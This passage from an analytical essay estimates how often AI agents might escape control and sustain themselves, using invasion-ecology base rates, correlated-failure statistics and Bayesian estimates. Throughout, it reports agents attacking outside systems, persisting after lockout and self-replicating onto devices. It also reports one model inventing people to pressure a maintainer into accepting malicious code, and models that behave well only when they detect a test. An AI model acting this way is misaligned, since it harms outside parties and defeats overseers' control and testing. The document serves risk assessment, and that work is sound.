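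This experiment produced one program for each combination of system, model and language, so it cannot show how alike repeated attempts by one model are. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to solve 224 programming problems, with five attempts for each combination of language and prompt style. Voting among five programs raised the average success rate from 88% to 91%. It achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the programs came from at least two models, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the wording of the prompt made hardly any difference.

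They also compared ordinary tests with edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Their score for how often two programs failed the same tests rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. Much of that rise may be an artefact, because the score equals the correlation multiplied by √(*T* − 1), where *T* is the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. The correlations themselves are roughly 0.68 and 0.77. But the gap in score between pairs from the same model and pairs from different models rose from 0.36 to 0.78, more than the extra tests would explain. Programs from the same model seem to become especially alike in unusual conditions.

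The 0.68 is far above the 0.09 from the AISI figures because it measures something different, the extent to which programs that failed at least one test of a given problem failed the same tests. Nogueira and colleagues also left out very easy and very hard problems, where nearly all programs would have passed or failed together. The 0.68 is therefore unsuitable as ρ for a bank estimating how many of its agents will go wrong tomorrow.

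### Different tasks and a shared trigger

Someone who counts each instance as a separate introduction can object that these experiments gave every model the same problem. In ordinary use, each of the bank's 5,000 copies works on a different customer's file. One might misread a signature and another might confuse two account numbers, and there is no reason for the two mistakes to happen on the same day.

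This is a fair description of most working days, and it suggests that the correlation between copies' failures is low in ordinary use. Copies given the same task also often behave differently, as Astra's did. But a correlation measured on ordinary days may not hold on an unusual one.

Suppose again that each of the bank's copies has an independent one-in-100,000 chance each day of doing something seriously harmful, so about ten scattered failures would occur over 200 ordinary working days. But on one day in a thousand, all the copies receive some input that makes half of them fail. The input might be a faulty update to their standing instructions, or a date that the model handles badly. There is an 82% chance that no such trigger would occur in 200 days, in which case the bank's statistician would find no sign of correlation. She might put the chance of five failures on the same day at about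 one in 400 million, even though a trigger would cause about 2,500.

With instances grouped by day, the correlation ρ is about 0.49 if trigger days are included and zero on ordinary days alone. The bank would probably get only the second figure from its records. Trigger days also account for about 98% of expected failures, so the ten scattered cases would be a poor guide to both the average failure rate and the correlation.

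A prompt could plausibly trigger a failure in many copies of a model at once. Nief and colleagues passed a liking for wolves to a model, and that liking dominated its answers under one prompt but almost vanished under another. If a company gave all its agents the wrong prompt, their behaviour would change together, whatever their tasks.

Copies could also fail together when they move from testing to real work. AISI says the main limitation of its Astra results is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, all its copies would pass because the test gave them the same reason to behave well, and all would lose that reason when they started real work.

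Bad information can also mislead many models at once, including models from different developers. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) placed AI agents in simulated financial markets. When the agents received deliberately misleading information, prices strayed five to seven times as far from their proper values as they did under ordinary noise, because the agents' errors were correlated. Two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. A firm that bought from several suppliers as a precaution might therefore get less protection than it expected. The study did not test whether the effect holds with more agents or outside these markets.

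A trigger can cause failures only in the copies it reaches. Hidden text in one customer's file would reach only the agent reading that file, whereas the same text in the bank's standing instructions would reach all 5,000. If the bank tested each change to the instructions on 50 copies for a day before giving it to the rest, a faulty change would cause about 25 failures instead of 2,500. Such testing would not help with a date that the model handles badly, because every copy encounters the date at the same time.

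## Matching the event counted to the unit

Knowing how alike the copies are helps an analyst decide how many trials she has, but she must also decide what counts as a failure. If she counts model releases, she could divide by 26 the number that ever broke a rule, the number that got into a stranger's computer, or the number that caused a disaster. The tens rule separates such events, with one rate for establishment and another for becoming a pest.

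### A ladder of events

Most of what people mean when they say that an AI has got out of control falls under one of five events.

| Event | What happens | Nearest stage of an invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned action | An agent does something its operator did not permit | None, since the animal is still in its cage |
| Entry | An agent runs code or reads private data on an outsider's system | Introduction |
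| Persistence | The agent keeps that access, or keeps running, after someone tries to remove it | Survival without a lasting population |
| Self-sustaining operation | The system keeps itself running without its operator's permission | Establishment |
| Major harm | Many people die, or losses are very large | Impact |

Entry matches introduction best because the agent is then somewhere its operator did not put it. A launched model is more like an imported species that has not yet escaped. Under the fuller tens rule, the chance of establishment to borrow is therefore 1% when counting launched models and 10% when counting entries.

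The events need not happen in this order. One agent could delete a hospital's records in an afternoon and never run again, while another could sit on a forgotten server for years and cause no harm. The rate of establishment is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the rate of major harm.

### The public record by late 2026

Unsanctioned actions were common. The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which tracks reported loss-of-control incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. That is about 340 in a month, but nobody knows how many agents were running, so the count can't be converted to a rate per agent. The rise from the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March could reflect more agents, worse agents or more people reporting them. Some unsanctioned actions are also mild. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that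 an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them.

Several models had also entered outside systems, some of them in Irregular's tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran code on dozens of its servers and gained full control of one, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

An October case is harder to classify. Trajectory Labs, a research company, told agents to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark involved. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language account, describes more than 200 attempts to reach the benchmark's evaluation logs. If none of the agents got in, this was an unsanctioned action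 and not an entry. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm that independently. An analyst who counts by model would therefore have to rely on Trajectory Labs' statement to assign the event to a model.

The evidence of persistence is weaker. The July agents kept working inside OpenAI's own infrastructure for about six days after Hugging Face locked them out. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's test that month, agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. These outlasted the agents that made them, but could have no effect until another agent found them.

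No public report had confirmed a case of self-sustaining operation. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* uses a strict definition from researchers in Singapore and Berkeley, under which an agent must earn money, hold it in a wallet it controls, buy its own computing power and replicate. The July agents did none of these. However, an agent could establish itself without meeting all four conditions, because one that steals computing power doesn't need to earn or spend money.

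In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether models could copy themselves onto cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. A small model got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware, and GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole replication process in simplified tests. The tests left out some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), so they show that models can replicate under easy conditions, not that any have become established.

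No one had traced major harm to an AI acting on its own, either. In November, after failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed instead to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router. Counting those outages as AI failures on the day they happened would have added three false events to the numerator.

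### One test under several denominators

The test in which agents left accounts behind is the best public record for comparing denominators, because AISI published both the failures and the number of attempts. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, with open internet access and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

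Mythos 5 had 43 of the runs, Sol had 35, and the other five models had 44 in total. Of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, one was Sol's, so the other nine were Mythos 5's.

| Unit | With an unsanctioned action | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run, all models | 10 | 122 | 8.2% |
| Run of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 20.9% |
| Run of GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 | 2.9% |
| Run of another model | 0 | 44 | 0% |
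| Model | 2 | 7 | 28.6% |
| Test configuration | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The 8.2% depends on how the institute divided its runs among the seven models. If it had run each model equally often and their individual rates had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 3.4%. If it had run only Mythos 5, the figure would have been 20.9%.

The rate per model also depends on how the runs were divided among the models. The five models with no recorded unsanctioned actions had about nine runs each. A model with Sol's rate of one in 35 would complete nine runs without an unsanctioned action 77% of the time, so the true number of models capable of such actions could easily be more than two.

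One event in one configuration is hardly enough to give a rate. We know about this configuration because something went wrong in it, and the institute says it already used tighter network controls in its other evaluations. The denominator of a rate per configuration would also have to include the configurations used in those evaluations.

The 19 actions are no better as a numerator. AISI says they came mainly from one agent's sustained effort to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and were not separate incidents. The agent also invented people to press the maintainer to accept the code. Dividing 19 by 122 gives an average of 0.16 actions per run, not a probability.

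Even the ten runs were not fully independent, because an agent left accounts and instructions on a public site and later agents used them. Some of the similarity arose without such contact, as when four runs of Mythos 5 separately used public tunnelling services to expose attack tools to the internet, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The effective number of independent runs is therefore below 122, but it can't be calculated from the published totals.

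None of the percentages in the table is comparable to a species rate. Two out of seven uses the most suitable unit, the trained model, but it counts models that took an unsanctioned action, and the tens rule has no rate for that. The comparable figure is the number of models that established themselves, which was zero out of seven. If each model had a 10% chance of establishing itself, all seven would fail 48% of the time, so the result is compatible with the tens rule and with a rate far below it. We also can't learn much from it about whether the models would have established themselves if left alone, because the institute ended every run within an hour of the alert.

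### The same models, further up the ladder

The institute followed the incident with a larger test, in which eight models faced 100 simulated security challenges. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how far each model went towards attacking an outsider. All eight sometimes investigated an outside target, seven developed and tested an attack, and six tried to deliver malicious code. The proportion of models that "failed" is therefore 100%, 88% or 75%, depending on which of these steps counts as failure.

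The first two steps have no effect outside the exercise, which is a good reason to start the count later. But a count that starts only at delivery would miss warning signs from a model that stopped only because of an obstacle. When Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short, they mostly cited practical barriers, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but it might if it faced fewer barriers.

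The rate per run was much lower than the rate per model for this last step. Mythos 5 attempted delivery in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 4.8 in 8%, and the others ranged from 7% down to zero. The plain average of the eight models' rates is 13.5%, whereas 75% of the models attempted delivery at least once.

Mythos 5's 60% is also far above the 21% of its July runs that included any unsanctioned action. The simulated agents began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, so every run started at a point where a shortcut was tempting. Some of the lower rates may be too low. Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in only 0.3% of runs, but newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from that.

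An analyst could also count an event only if the model knew it was doing wrong. During the July incident, Mythos 5 had described its real targets as part of the exercise. When the researchers replayed that situation with simulated tools, the models that attacked had explicitly considered possible harm in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. Counting only those cases would remove at least two-fifths of each model's events. This might be reasonable for assigning blame, but the maintainer of an attacked project faces the same risk even if the agent thought he was fictional.

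### Estimating a rate from no events

No establishments were counted, so dividing by the number of trials gives a rate of zero. This doesn't show that establishment is impossible, just as three tails in a row don't show that a coin can't land heads.

A common remedy is to start with a probability distribution for the unknown rate and update it on the record. One standard choice is the beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5, written Beta(0.5, 0.5). After *k* events in *N* trials, the average of the updated distribution is

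(*k* + 0.5) / (*N* + 1)

The starting distribution has the same effect on this average as adding one trial with half an event. With no events in *N* trials, the estimate is 0.5/(*N* + 1).

The table applies this to the invented counts from the opening example, supposing that none of the systems established itself.

| Unit | Trials without an establishment | Estimated rate per trial | Expected in the next *N* trials |
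|---|---|---|---|
| Model release | 26 | 1.9% | 0.48 |
| Deployment environment | 300 | 0.17% | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned variant | 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.50 |
| Agent instance | 1,000,000 | 0.00005% | 0.50 |

The rates differ by a factor of about 37,000, but the forecasts are almost the same, because an analyst who divides by a larger number then multiplies by that larger number again:

*N* × 0.5 / (*N* + 1) ≈ 0.5

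The chance of at least one establishment in the next period is about 29% in every row. The borrowed 1% does not shrink as the count grows, so it gave anywhere from 0.26 to 10,000 harmful cases for the same period.

So the choice of unit barely affects the forecast when both the rate and the count come from the same AI record, but it matters a great deal when the rate comes from species. The forecast of half an event comes from the starting distribution, not from evidence about AI. With Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the forecast is about one event and the chance of at least one is about 50%. Switching between these two standard starting distributions therefore changes the forecast more than going from 26 trials to a million does.

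Using the same starting distribution for every unit is also slightly incoherent. Before any data, Beta(0.5, 0.5) has an average of 50%, so it predicts 13 establishments among 26 releases but half a million among the instances, and nobody expects both. A consistent analyst would choose a distribution for one unit and work out what it implied for the others, so that her forecasts agreed exactly.

Some people will want to start from the ecological rate and update it with the AI record. Suppose an analyst gives the borrowed 1% as much weight as one establishment among 100 species. After 26 releases without an establishment, her estimate falls to 0.79%, so she expects about 0.21 establishments in the next 26. If she instead counts a million instances without an establishment, the record far outweighs the borrowed figure, and she expects about one in the next million. The choice of unit then changes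 her forecast by a factor of about five, compared with tens of thousands if she doesn't update the rate.

### When the next period is different

The cancellation also depends on the event being rare. If only one instance establishes itself, the analyst counts one event whether the unit is the instance or the release. When events are common, the numerators differ, as they did in the institute's test with ten runs but only two models.

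The forecast also depends on whether the next period has the same mix of units as the last. Suppose developers again release 26 models, but customers run ten million instances, up from one million. Counting releases still gives a forecast of about half an establishment, with a 29% chance of at least one. Counting instances gives a forecast of five, with a 70% chance of at least one. The analyst then has to decide whether the nine million additional instances bring new chances of failure or repeat the old ones.

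A more serious difficulty is that many past releases may not have been real trials. A model too weak to copy itself outside a data centre could not have established itself there, so including it in the denominator is like counting a fish released in a desert as a failed invasion. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models could match GLM-5.2's performance in their simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate. Suppose only two of the 26 past releases were capable of copying themselves outside a data centre. The estimated rate for capable models is then 0.5/3, or about 17%. If all of the next 26 are capable, the forecast rises from half an establishment to more than four.

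These numbers are invented, and a 17% estimate based on two trials depends mostly on the starting distribution. But the example shows why a long run of safe releases is weak evidence about a new ability.

### How long each trial has lasted

A release that has been on sale for three weeks has had less time to go wrong than one on sale for two years. An analyst can allow for this by dividing by time in use instead of by the number of releases. With the corresponding starting distribution for rates over time, no events in *T* release-years gives an estimate of 0.5/*T* per release-year. If the 26 releases have each been in use for a year, the estimate is about 1.9% a year. If they average three months each, it is 7.7%.

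This estimate assumes that the danger is constant while a model is in use. People may give a model more powerful tools as they come to trust it, which would make the later months more dangerous than the early ones.

Ecologists have longer records, but they also have to choose when to stop observing. People introduced the crested myna, a bird, to Vancouver in the 1890s. Its population there reached about 20,000 in the late 1920s and died out in 2003. King and Reed (2016), in *Successful population establishment from small introductions*, ask whether the introduction was a success because the birds lasted a century or a failure because they died out. A rate calculated in 1930 would have included it as an establishment.

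Oro and Tirabassi (2026), in *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa*, followed 47 waterbird species across 53 restored Spanish wetlands for 40 years. Only about 20% of colonisations persisted in the long term, and more than 75% of the populations they classified had boomed and then declined at least once. These were native birds returning to places where conditions had improved, so the 20% is not a rate for introduced species. It still suggests that an observer who stopped after a few good years would record too many establishments.

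The public record of AI agents entering outside systems covers less than a year, and operators usually ended the trial. OpenAI switched off the July agents on its infrastructure, whereas a failed bird population dies out on its own. The shutdown counts in favour of monitoring, but we don't know how long the agents would otherwise have lasted.

### Unrecorded failures and mistaken successes

The wetland staff visited almost daily in the breeding season, so they noticed small groups that arrived and disappeared. Most introductions had no such observers, so many failed ones are missing from the species record.

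Records of success can be wrong as well. King and Reed traced 23 reports of birds establishing themselves from a single release of 30 or fewer, and the original sources supported only two. In many of the others, people had released more birds nearby or nobody had recorded the number. For bulbuls in Florida, a researcher had estimated the figure of 10 to 20 birds from the size of the later population, and subsequent authors repeated it as fact.

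The AI record lacks some failures as well as most of the harmless trials. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it discovered its incident because general security monitoring detected traffic through Tor, an anonymity network. It has since searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, iTnews reports.

Undetected failures matter more when the count is zero than when it is large. Ten undetected incidents would barely change the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's monthly total, but one undetected establishment would make the count of zero wrong. If people would notice only half of all establishments, the estimated rate after observing none roughly doubles, whether the unit is a release or an instance.

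Detection could also come late. Zhou and Freeman think a model spreading across household devices might double only every few days. Starting from one device and doubling every five days, it would occupy 64 devices after a month and about 4,000 after two. An analyst who stopped counting after the first month could easily have recorded no establishment.
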